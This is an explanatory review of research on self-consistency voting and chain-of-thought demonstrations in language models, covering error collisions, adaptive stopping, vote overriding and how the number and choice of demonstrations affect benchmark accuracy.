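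The evidence for this is thinner than the title suggests. Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, so 0.4 points is a single question. Loo also had a second model read all the sampled solutions and pick the most consistent answer, rather than counting votes, so the chosen answer could have had few votes. Loo found that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 declined slightly beyond 15 samples, and attributed the decline to occasional wrong solutions that the second model failed to filter out. In a plain count, a few wrong answers cannot outvote an answer that nearly all the samples share, so the decline may be due to the second model's choices or to chance.

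Pro's gain of 1.6 points also looks different when compared with what was left to gain. The model had two points of room and voting recovered 80% of it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses this measure, called the share of available headroom:

(accuracy with m samples − accuracy with one) / (1 − accuracy with one).

Applied to the results so far and to one of Althoubi's models, it changes their order considerably.

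| Source | Model and test | m | Accuracy, % | Gain in points | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM, MultiArith | 40 | 94.7 → 99.3 | 4.6 | 87% |
| Loo | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 15 | 98.0 → 99.6 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM, GSM8K | 40 | 56.5 → 74.4 | 17.9 | 41% |
| Althoubi | Qwen3-8B without reasoning, MATH-500 | 8 | 84.4 → 89.4 | 5.0 | 32% |
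| Althoubi | Qwen3-8B with reasoning, MATH-500 | 8 | 94.8 → 96.4 | 1.6 | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM, CSQA | 40 | 79.0 → 80.7 | 1.7 | 8% |
| Bahuguna | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 34.2 → 36.9 | 2.7 | 4% |

Voting raised the scores of PaLM on CSQA and Gemini on MATH-500 by about the same number of points, but it removed a twelfth of PaLM's errors and four-fifths of Gemini's. The share of errors removed is less reliable when a model already scores close to 100%. A model that scores 98% on 250 questions gets only five wrong, so one question more or less changes the share by 20 percentage points. The share also doesn't show whether the gain is worth using 15 times the tokens.

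### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

In most comparisons between reasoning models and other models, the models also differ in training data and size. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Each model answered every question in five test sets eight times in each mode.

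A vote can discard wrong answers if they differ from one another, so Althoubi measured how often two of a model's wrong answers to the same question match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, suppose six of eight answers to the pen problem are wrong: 17 three times, 9 twice and 4 once. The index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.27. If all six were 17, it would be 1. The table gives the average over the questions with at least two wrong answers. AMC is another mathematics competition.

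| Test set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence is mainly their consistent direction. Reasoning also left fewer questions with wrong answers, and these could have been the harder ones. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index again rose in all nine cases with enough questions.

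On average, voting recovered at least as large a share of the available headroom for reasoning models as for models without reasoning, even though the reasoning models' more similar errors should make voting less useful. On MATH-500, four reasoning models gained an average of 1.1 points from eight samples, against 3.5 for four models or modes without reasoning. But the reasoning models had only about a third as much room to improve, so the average shares of headroom recovered were 25.0% and 24.9%. Individual models ranged from 17% to 32%, so the close match is partly luck, but there is no sign of a threefold difference. On the other four sets, the reasoning models recovered more of their headroom, 16.3% against 9.1%.

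Reasoning also has a second effect that offsets the first, which is to reduce the number of questions where fewer than half of the samples are right. Voting risks failing mainly on these questions. On average across the ten comparisons, they made up 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. Voting does seem to work less well on them with reasoning on, where the correct answer won 9.8% of the time, compared with 14.4% with reasoning off, though this difference could be chance. When most samples were right, voting chose a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time.

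If a model can answer with reasoning on or off, turning it on can improve accuracy more than voting does. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on scored 94.8% with a single answer of about 5,250 tokens. With reasoning off, voting over eight answers scored 89.4% and used about 9,600 tokens in total.

### Agreement is a weak sign of correctness

Wang and colleagues found that the model answered GSM8K questions correctly more often when its samples agreed more. They suggested using agreement to estimate the model's confidence, but this estimate can be badly wrong on harder tests.

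In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Across the models and tests, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct vote ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that agreement ranked the questions perfectly. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding reran part of the experiment with fixed versions, and GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, although both models were 48% accurate.

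Ding shuffled the answer options and found that some of this agreement came from a bias toward certain positions in the list. Chain-of-thought prompting helped somewhat. For GPT-4.1 mini, it lowered the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

When agreement is unreliable, another option is to weight each vote by the model's confidence in the answer. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods, using signals such as token probabilities and output length, on eight models and five test sets. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote nearly always chose the same answer as the plain vote, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time.

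Discarding low-confidence samples changes more votes and can raise or lower accuracy. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), which used up to 512 samples per question, keeping only the most confident 10% raised accuracy by 1.2 points on average. Accuracy rose in 12 of 20 settings, by up to 9.4 points, and fell in the other eight, by up to 4.7. The losses came from questions where the model was confident in a wrong answer.

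Bahuguna's results suggest why confidence helps so little in choosing among answers to one question. Even when a sample from Qwen2.5-7B contradicted the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next option. The chain of thought has apparently settled the answer before the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability mostly reflects the chain's conclusion.

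### Stopping when the samples agree

Drawing a fixed number of samples uses as much compute on a question with unanimous answers as on a disputed one. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after each sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. Let x be the leader's true share of the votes between the top two answers. The method treats all values of x from 0 to 1 as equally likely before sampling. After v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, x follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when the probability that x exceeds one half passes 95%.

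Sampling can stop after four matching answers, which give 96.9% confidence, but not after three, which give only 93.8%. If one answer disagrees, the most common answer needs six votes. If the answers stay divided, sampling continues to the maximum, usually 40.

Over 17 data sets and three models, this took 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10 samples per question instead of 40, and its accuracy went from 76.4% to 76.2%. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model whose answers agreed less, needed about 22.

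The rule predicts which answer would win a full vote, and it stops just as quickly when the samples agree on a wrong answer. Bahuguna tested a similar rule on GPQA Diamond. It accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of eight samples agreed and otherwise took 64 samples. With this rule, Qwen2.5-7B used about 40 samples per question on average, over a third fewer than the full vote. It scored 36.8%, against 36.9% for the full vote, so the rule did not avoid the harm from voting.

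*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews several of the many refinements proposed since. One stops sampling when all the answers in a recent window match. Others estimate how difficult each question is and divide a shared sampling budget among the questions accordingly. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines the answer counts with the model's confidence, so a few confident answers can end sampling sooner. Other methods provide a statistical guarantee that the chosen answer is the one the model would give most often, though it may still be wrong.

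Yang and colleagues' method takes a greedy answer first, then samples more answers and votes only if the model's token probabilities or features of the question suggest that voting would help. It skipped between 45% and 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting. The accuracy figure is very uncertain because the models answered so few questions correctly.

### Overriding the vote

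A method that could tell when to reject a wrong majority could correct it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this with three open-weight reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in 43% of cases. Even a perfect method of choosing among the sampled answers would therefore leave more than half of the errors uncorrected.

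Ma and Zhang generated eight more answers in each of three ways: the same model reasoned again, the same model wrote programs that a computer ran, or a different model reasoned about the problem. They replaced the answer chosen by the original vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column is an average over several different models, some better and some worse than the original.

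| Agreement required | Same model reasons again | Programs | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.7 | +0.4 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the outcome. This is expected, because the new answers come from the same distribution as the old ones and so seldom agree on a different answer. When the vote was wrong, the new answers usually split several ways or repeated the error.

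Programs did better because they corrected more answers than they made wrong. When five of the eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.8 votes per 100 and made 0.7 wrong. When six had to agree, they corrected 2.6 and made none wrong. Running the programs seems to matter. In a smaller test with one model, Ma and Zhang had the model predict what its programs would print, and at the threshold they used, the predictions never overrode a vote. This agrees with Sprague and colleagues' finding that software carries out calculations more reliably than a model does in written steps. The numbers are small, though. When all eight programs had to agree, they changed the vote on only eight different problems.

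The largest gains came from a better helper model, but then the original model was no longer needed. The weakest of the three, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 69.6% by voting over its own answers and 83.6% when at least five of eight answers from Qwen3-30B could override that vote. A vote over the eight Qwen answers alone scored 84.0%.

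## How many demonstrations did the original method need, and why did more not steadily help?

Self-consistency increases the number of sampled answers, m, without changing the prompt. The number of demonstrations in that prompt, k, usually came from an earlier paper.

| Method | Task | k |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad, prompted | Polynomials | 4 |
| Scratchpad, prompted | Python programs | 3 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Most word problems | 8 |
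| Few-shot chain of thought | AQuA | 4 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | CSQA | 7 |
| Self-consistency | Most word problems | 8 |
| Self-Notes | Word problems | 5 or 8 |
| Self-Notes | Tracking variables in programs | 5 |

Wei and colleagues did no prompt engineering on their eight demonstrations for word problems. The self-consistency researchers and others reused the same set, so eight became standard through copying, not through a search for the best number. Later papers disagree on how many demonstrations Wei and colleagues used for the coin-flip task. *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (Jin and Lu, 2024) gives four, while *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives eight.

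### What happened when the original researchers varied k

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting generally kept its advantage over direct prompting on five data sets as the number of demonstrations changed. They did not have enough computing power to repeat this test on the other data sets. In preliminary experiments, they also increased the number of demonstrations in the direct-prompting baseline from 8 to 16, but its accuracy did not rise enough to catch up with chain of thought.

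The test with 16 examples rules out the explanation that chain-of-thought demonstrations work simply because they are longer and give the model more text about the task. If that were the reason, twice as many question-and-answer pairs should have closed much of the gap.

Neither test shows that k is unimportant. Suppose chain of thought scored 40% with one demonstration and 60% with eight, while direct prompting scored 15% and 18%. Chain of thought would beat direct prompting at both values of k, but a user with only one demonstration would score 20 points lower with it than a user with eight.

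It is also difficult to change k without changing the choice or order of examples. Wei and colleagues drew three random sets of eight examples from the GSM8K training data and tried each on MAWPS. LaMDA scored 53.9%, 54.2% and 60.9%, a spread of 7 points with k fixed. For one of the sets, reordering the examples gave a standard deviation of 4.7 points. A curve based on one set of demonstrations for each k could therefore rise or fall by several points for reasons unrelated to their number.

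### One random demonstration against eight

Chen and colleagues examined k more closely with code-davinci-002, the Codex model that Wei and colleagues had tested, on eight data sets (six of word problems, CSQA and the coin-flip task). For each question, they compared a prompt containing one of Wei and colleagues' demonstrations, picked at random, with a prompt containing the whole set, usually seven or eight. Using only one demonstration lowered scores by 0 to 7 points across prompts with and without chains of thought.

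The comparison is fair because a random choice does not depend on whether the answer is right. The loss was sometimes noticeable, though. On GSM8K, accuracy was roughly 52% with one demonstration and 60% with eight, a difference of about a hundred questions out of 1,319.

To find out why one demonstration did so well, Chen and colleagues tried each demonstration alone on each question. They called a demonstration positive for a question if the model then answered correctly, and negative otherwise. They called a question easy if at least six of the eight demonstrations were positive for it, and hard if at most one was. The table gives the percentage of easy and hard questions with chain-of-thought prompts.

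| Data set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| SingleEq | 89.0 | 5.3 |
| AddSub | 82.5 | 6.1 |
| SVAMP | 62.6 | 14.3 |
| CSQA | 58.0 | 13.0 |
| GSM8K | 40.0 | 28.3 |
| AQuA | 28.3 | 55.1 |

On MultiArith, nearly any single demonstration was enough for nearly any question, so seven more could add little. Chen and colleagues concluded that easy questions dominate the usual test sets and hide the effect of the number of demonstrations. This fits most of the table, but easy questions are not a majority on GSM8K, and AQuA has almost twice as many hard questions as easy ones. AQuA also has only four demonstrations, so the definitions of easy and hard cannot apply to it as stated.

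They then used these counts to estimate the accuracy of a random demonstration. If a share pₙ of the questions has n positive demonstrations out of N, the estimate is

Σ pₙ × n/N.

This gives 52% for GSM8K and 71% for CSQA, which matches the measured accuracy. The match is nearly guaranteed because a random demonstration succeeds on a question with probability n/N by definition, so the formula does not explain the result.

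### Why a "positive" demonstration seems to beat eight

Chen and colleagues claim that one well-chosen demonstration does far better than all eight. On GSM8K, they report about 60% accuracy with the full set and about 83% with a single positive demonstration for each question. They infer that the model cannot distinguish helpful demonstrations from unhelpful ones, and that the unhelpful ones mislead it.

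However, a demonstration counts as positive only because the model got that question right with it. The 83% is the share of questions that the model answered correctly in at least one of eight attempts, while the 60% comes from one attempt per question. Eight attempts would do better than one even if the demonstrations had no influence at all. If each attempt succeeded independently 60% of the time, the chance of at least one success would be

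1 − 0.4⁸ = 99.9%.

The actual figure is much lower because the attempts are not independent. The model gets some questions right with almost any demonstration and others with almost none. Differences between questions can produce these results even if the demonstrations are equally good. Suppose that, with any of the eight demonstrations, the chance of a correct answer is 95% on 40% of the questions, 45% on another 25%, and 8% on the remaining 35%. The model then answers 52% of the questions correctly with one random demonstration, and 82% correctly with at least one of the eight. Both numbers are almost the same as those for GSM8K.

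Greedy decoding does not remove the problem, because changing any part of the prompt can still change an uncertain answer. Showing that a positive demonstration suits a question would require it to keep working when the question is reworded or the answer is sampled again. Another useful control would be to try each question eight times with the same demonstration and count how many were answered correctly at least once.

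The same selection affects an experiment in which Chen and colleagues added more demonstrations of one kind. On easy questions, they started with a positive demonstration and added other positive ones, up to six, and accuracy fell. On hard questions, they started with a negative demonstration and added other negative ones, and accuracy rose. They took the fall as a sign that demonstrations interfere with each other, and the rise as a sign that the model can combine useful pieces from several poor ones.

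The first curve starts at 100% and the second at 0% by construction, so accuracy can only stay level or fall on the easy questions and stay level or rise on the hard ones. (The reported starting point on GSM8K was nearly 99%, so even the selected prompts did not all succeed.) This is regression to the mean, in which cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again. In the example above, a question with a 95% chance of success that was answered correctly the first time would still be answered wrong 5% of the time with a new prompt.

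A third comparison has the same flaw. Chen and colleagues grouped the questions by their number of positive demonstrations and found that using all eight demonstrations helped mainly on the harder groups. By definition, a single demonstration scores 100% in the group with eight positives, where the full prompt cannot do better, and zero in the group with none, where it cannot do worse.

Interference may still exist. It would show up if accuracy on the easy questions fell below the average for a single demonstration that wasn't used to select those questions. For example, the researchers could have classified the questions with four of the demonstrations and run the comparison with the other four.

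This selection does not affect the result for a random demonstration or the finding that many of the test questions leave little room for improvement. The 83% is also the highest score that any method of choosing one of these eight demonstrations for each question could have reached with this model and these prompts, and a real method would have to choose without seeing the answer.

### Curves that rise, level off or fall

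Later experiments on other tasks do not agree on a best number.

| Source | Task | Values of k | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Questions that combine several facts | 0 to 10 | Accuracy rose from 2 to 8, with no further gain at 10 |
| Jin and Lu | Everyday knowledge | Half and full sets | Higher accuracy with full sets |
| Jin and Lu | Arithmetic | Half and full sets | Little change |
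| Xu and Ma | Counting a given letter in a word | 0, 4, 8 | Gains for open-weight models |
| Xu and Ma | Finding substrings, counting distinct letters | 0, 4, 8 | Losses for most models |

*Self-prompted Chain-of-Thought on Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2023) shows the clearest rise in accuracy with more demonstrations. In its method, SP-CoT, a model writes a pool of questions, each with a chain of two to four linked facts. The program groups similar questions into k clusters and uses the question closest to the test question from each cluster as a demonstration. Wang, Li and Zhao ran GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions from each of four test sets. Average accuracy improved as k went from 2 to 8 and stopped improving at 10, so they chose 8 as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

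This is one of the few cases in which researchers tested several values before settling on eight. But the clusters change with k, so the prompts with 8 and 10 demonstrations may contain different examples. The way the examples were chosen also affected the results when k was fixed. Taking the closest question from each cluster gave an average of 26.1%, and choosing at random gave 25.4%. Taking the most similar questions in the whole pool gave only 24.1%, perhaps because the examples were too much alike.

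Jin and Lu instead removed half of the demonstrations, using GPT-3.5 and comparing three ways of writing them. The first row of the table below uses the hand-written sets. Auto-CoT groups the test questions by similarity, picks one from each group and has the model write its chain of thought with the "Let's think step by step" instruction. ECHO, Jin and Lu's own method, starts the same way, then has the model rewrite each chain with the others as demonstrations, which makes their style more uniform. Each cell gives accuracy in percent with the full set, then with half of it.

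| Demonstrations | Arithmetic | Commonsense | Symbolic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 82.1 → 81.0 | 69.7 → 64.8 | 88.5 → 90.2 | 80.9 → 79.6 |
| Auto-CoT | 80.8 → 81.1 | 65.7 → 64.5 | 87.8 → 88.7 | 79.2 → 79.3 |
| ECHO | 83.1 → 83.3 | 70.5 → 66.2 | 90.3 → 90.0 | 82.0 → 81.2 |

Halving the number of demonstrations hurt accuracy most on commonsense questions. With the hand-written demonstrations, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8% on CSQA and from 63.2% to 58.8% on StrategyQA. Both drops are about three times their standard error if the scores are treated as independent samples, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. They could still be due to which demonstrations were removed. Average arithmetic accuracy hardly changed, although it fell 3.2 points on SVAMP and rose 1.2 on AQuA. On the coin-flip task, accuracy was higher with half the demonstrations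 (98.6%) than with all of them (95.4%).

Jin and Lu suggest that ECHO withstands the cut better than hand-written demonstrations because each rewritten chain retains patterns from the removed chains. One reason to doubt this is that Auto-CoT's overall accuracy did not fall at all in their table, although its chains were never rewritten. Differences of about one point between the methods are probably too small to need an explanation.

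The losses in the last row of the first table come from *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024), which tested models on four tasks that people find trivial: counting how many times a letter occurs in a word, checking whether a word contains a given substring, finding a word's length and counting its distinct letters. For each test question, Xu and Ma drew four or eight solved examples at random. On the first task, open-weight models did much better with examples, and eight helped more than four. But examples made GPT-4o and most of the open-weight models worse at finding substrings and counting distinct letters. Reasoning before answering helped more consistently, improving results on all four tasks and bringing GPT-4o close to 100%.

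*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the same period, summarises several other experiments in which accuracy improved markedly from zero to two demonstrations and only slightly after that. Results also depended more on which demonstrations were chosen when there were very few. Adding demonstrations can therefore make a prompt more dependable even where it does not raise average accuracy.

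### What the first few demonstrations provide

A likely reason for the early plateau is that much of the benefit comes from showing the model what kind of output to produce. One or two examples are enough to show that it should write short steps in sentences and finish with "The answer is". Kojima and colleagues' results support this, since their instruction, without any demonstrations, produced most of the gain that eight demonstrations did.

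Experiments with incorrect reasoning point to the same conclusion. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), Boshi Wang and colleagues gave models demonstrations with invalid steps. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, even completely wrong reasoning could help about as much as correct reasoning if it was coherent, meaning that each step relied only on information that had appeared earlier.

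For the demonstration in which Tom bakes 2 trays of 6 rolls and sells 4, the chain "2 trays of 6 rolls is 8 rolls. 8 − 4 = 4" has a calculation error, but its second step uses the result of its first. The chain "2 trays of 6 rolls is 12 rolls. 30 − 4 = 26" is incoherent because the 30 appears in neither the problem nor the first step. If the model mainly picks up the pattern of building each step on the last, an example with a calculation error can still show that pattern, and a sixth or seventh correct example adds little.

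The correctness of the demonstrations still matters somewhat, since putting random numbers in them slightly lowered LaMDA's accuracy in the self-consistency experiments. The right format is also not enough if the demonstrations come from the wrong task. On MultiArith, demonstrations from CSQA helped Kojima and colleagues' model far less than the instruction alone.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, offer a theory of what demonstrations contribute beyond format. In their account, demonstrations help the model identify which task it should perform, and a good set leaves little doubt. One of their examples is the prompt

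Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?

The rule could be "name the capital" or "name the largest city", so both Washington and New York are reasonable answers. If the two pairs are instead Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul, only "name the largest city" fits, even though k is still 2.

The example also shows why adding demonstrations can have no effect. Suppose the model starts with equal odds on the two rules. Each pair multiplies the odds by how much better it fits one rule than the other. Japan → Tokyo fits both equally, so it multiplies the odds by one, as would Egypt → Cairo or any similar pair. Australia → Canberra would resolve the doubt. A new demonstration helps when it rules out a possibility that the earlier ones left open.

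This may partly explain why one demonstration helps so much on word problems. The question already states what to find, which leaves little ambiguity about the task. In *CSQA* and *StrategyQA*, several answers may seem defensible, and examples might help the model learn what the question writers considered correct. That would fit Jin and Lu's results, but they did not test it.

Tong and colleagues express the idea as a limit on the model's error, or loss. For a prompt unlike those in training, they prove that

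loss on the new prompt ≤ O(κ^(L²)) × largest loss on the training prompts.

κ is greater than 1 and grows as the new prompt gets further from the training prompts. L measures how sharply the loss can change along a path from the new prompt to a familiar one. Ambiguous demonstrations make L large because replacing one pair can switch the model to a different rule.

The exponent comes from the method of proof. Tong and colleagues approximate the loss along the path with a polynomial, and a classical theorem limits how fast a polynomial can grow outside a region where its size is known. That limit grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree n. The approximation error is at most L/(2√n), so a steeper loss needs a polynomial whose degree grows with L². The resulting bound is very loose, allowing the loss to grow by a factor of around 500 when κ = 2 and L = 3. The proof also treats prompts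 as points joined by a continuous path, whereas real prompts are separate strings of text. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying which properties of a prompt matter than for predicting accuracy.

They extend the bound to chains of thought by summing one such term per step. Steps help if the model already handles each of them well and the demonstrations make each one clear. They also prove that the influence of an instruction's wording on the model's output has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations, k, grows. This does not hold when the prompt attaches different wrong instructions to different demonstrations. More demonstrations can therefore make a badly worded prompt less harmful, which is a different benefit from raising the accuracy of a good one.

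### How a correct demonstration can do harm

Redundancy among demonstrations can explain why accuracy levels off, but not why it falls. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, provide better evidence of harm than the experiment with positive and negative demonstrations, because they selected nothing based on the model's answers. They kept the number of demonstrations fixed, made some of them less like the test questions while keeping them correct, and measured accuracy over the whole test set.

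In their terms, a demonstration is correct if its answer is right. Its utility is the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it. Utility depends on the other demonstrations and on the test questions, so a correct demonstration can have negative utility.

For logic problems, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises, but left the reasoning and final answers unchanged. The table gives percent accuracy on the hard problems in the ProverQA dataset, averaged over five runs.

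| Model | No demonstrations | 8 original | 2 of 8 changed | All 8 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 53.0 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 58.3 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56.5 | 74.5 | 71.1 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 59.3 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 82.0 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Changing all eight demonstrations lowered the four older models' scores by 3.7 to 6.9 points. The smallest model lost all the benefit of having demonstrations, but the other three kept most of it, still scoring at least 11 points higher than with none. Changing only two had a small and uneven effect, and the newer Qwen model's score hardly changed.

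The researchers similarly added irrelevant quantities to word problems. A problem about marbles might also state their weight, for instance, while the question and solution stayed the same. With 16 demonstrations, only the smallest Llama 2 model clearly got worse on the complex problems. Both the smallest and the largest clearly got worse on the simple ones, so larger models were not reliably less affected.

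Qiu and colleagues explain the losses as a shift in evidence. The model uses all the demonstrations to infer what the questions will be like, which details matter and how to treat the rest. If a share ρ of the demonstrations comes from an unusual version of the task, the evidence is a mixture with weights 1 − ρ and ρ. Adding four unusual examples to a prompt with four typical ones raises ρ from 0 to 0.5. All eight examples are correct, but together they represent the test questions less well than the original four did.

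That would account for curves that fall as k grows, but the experiments held k fixed, so they do not test it directly. They also show harm from deliberately unusual demonstrations. Randomly chosen examples from the same source as the test questions, like those in Xu and Ma's counting study, should not shift the evidence in this way, so the losses there need a different explanation. Demonstrations may act partly as a change of wording, to which these tasks are very sensitive. When Xu and Ma rephrased the question about distinct letters without adding any examples, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 78.0% to 95.8% across five short versions.

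### Order and length

A set of four demonstrations has 24 possible orders, and a set of eight has 40,320. Most experiments test only one or a few orders, so part of the apparent effect of the number of demonstrations may be an effect of their order. The effect of order varies by task. Reordering the demonstrations in Wei and colleagues' main prompt barely changed LaMDA's GSM8K score (standard deviation 0.4 points). But they cite earlier work on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, in which GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the examples.

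Qiu and colleagues used the same kind of review task to test whether the position of unusual demonstrations matters, and the effect differed between models. They negated 28 of the 32 examples, as in "I can't say this film is wonderful", and corrected the labels. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 58.1% when the negated examples were closest to the test question and 72.9% when they were scattered at random, which suggests that the last examples have the most influence. But two other small models did better with the negated examples at the end than with them scattered, scoring 92.8% against 88.6% and 98.9% against 93.1%. The survey by Yu and colleagues also found no order that works best across models and tasks.

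Prompt length is the possible cause with the least evidence. In another version of the review experiment, Qiu and colleagues replaced examples with unrelated factual sentences such as "The sun rises in the east", and accuracy fell only slightly, much less than it did with correct examples of an unusual kind. Eight demonstrations also fitted easily into the context windows of 2022. Extra demonstrations do put more text between the model and the instruction at the start, and other studies have found that models can overlook material in the middle of long inputs, but this is a more plausible problem for prompts with hundreds of demonstrations.

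## Do current models need demonstrations at all?

Instruction-tuned models usually write out their steps without being shown how, so demonstrations now help only if they improve on a prompt with none (k = 0) and perhaps a short instruction. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of prompt on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

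Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. So k = 0 here means zero-shot chain of thought, which scored lower than prompting with eight demonstrations in Kojima and colleagues' experiments.

### A scorer that read the wrong number

At first, demonstrations seemed to help. On GSM8K, prompts with Wei and colleagues' examples consistently scored higher than prompts with none. Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to answer extraction in OpenCompass, the open-source evaluation program they were using:

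1. The program takes the last number in the output as the model's answer.
2. Each demonstration ends with a sentence such as "So the answer is 6", with the 6 in a box. A model that has just read several of these tends to end its own solution the same way, so the last number is its answer.
3. Without demonstrations, the model still boxes its answer, but it may do so in the middle of a sentence and keep writing.
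4. If another number follows the box, the program marks a correct solution wrong.

If a solution to the problem about Ana's pens ended "Ana has 7 pens left out of 12", the program would record 12 as the answer, even if the 7 were in a box. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program recorded 12.

When the scoring program was changed to read the number in the box, the prompt with no demonstrations (k = 0) scored higher than every prompt with demonstrations. This comparison was uneven because only the k = 0 scores were corrected. In later experiments all the scores were corrected, and in most settings accuracy with demonstrations was about the same as at k = 0 or lower.

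To find out which part of a demonstration had helped under the old scoring, they replaced parts of the text with "xxx". Accuracy fell when they removed the questions and fell further when they also removed the reasoning. The closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped on its own, and accuracy returned to the uncorrected k = 0 level only when they removed that too. The phrase contains no mathematics, so it can only have helped by showing the model how to end its answer.

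### Better demonstrations for stronger models

Wei and colleagues' examples are simple and the same for every question, so better-chosen examples might have helped more. Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training data. One picked them at random, and another took those most similar to the test question. Others favoured solutions with many steps, looked for variety, balanced variety against similarity, or evaluated whole sets of examples together. None reliably beat using no examples (k = 0).

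They also varied the number of demonstrations, k, for two Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, demonstrations chosen for having many solution steps beat using none by about 0.2 points at k = 4 or 6, or roughly three questions out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly every prompt with demonstrations scored lower than the prompt without them.

Average scores with and without demonstrations were similar, but many individual answers changed. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 91 questions wrong both with and without eight demonstrations, 92 wrong only without them, and 91 wrong only with them. The demonstrations therefore changed the result on 183 questions, or 14% of the test, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. If each change was equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 1 point. Cheng and colleagues ran each prompt once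 with greedy decoding, so their results can't show whether differences that small are real.

Stronger models might need more sophisticated examples, so Cheng and colleagues tested examples with solutions written by Qwen2.5-Max, a larger model, and by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. These generally worked better than the usual eight examples. In a few settings, such as Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max, they also beat using no examples (k = 0).

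In most settings, though, accuracy barely changed when Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in the solutions with "XXX", shuffled the words, or replaced every word. They concluded that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations and rely on the instruction and the question. Attention maps of Qwen2.5-7B also showed little weight on the demonstrations.

The demonstrations evidently changed many answers without making them more accurate on average. "Ignore" is therefore too strong a word, because greedy decoding would give identical answers if the demonstrations had no influence.

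Demonstrations did significantly improve the results of some weaker and older models, namely Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7 billion and the original Qwen-7B. Cheng and colleagues had corrected the scoring in this test, so better answer formatting does not explain the gains.

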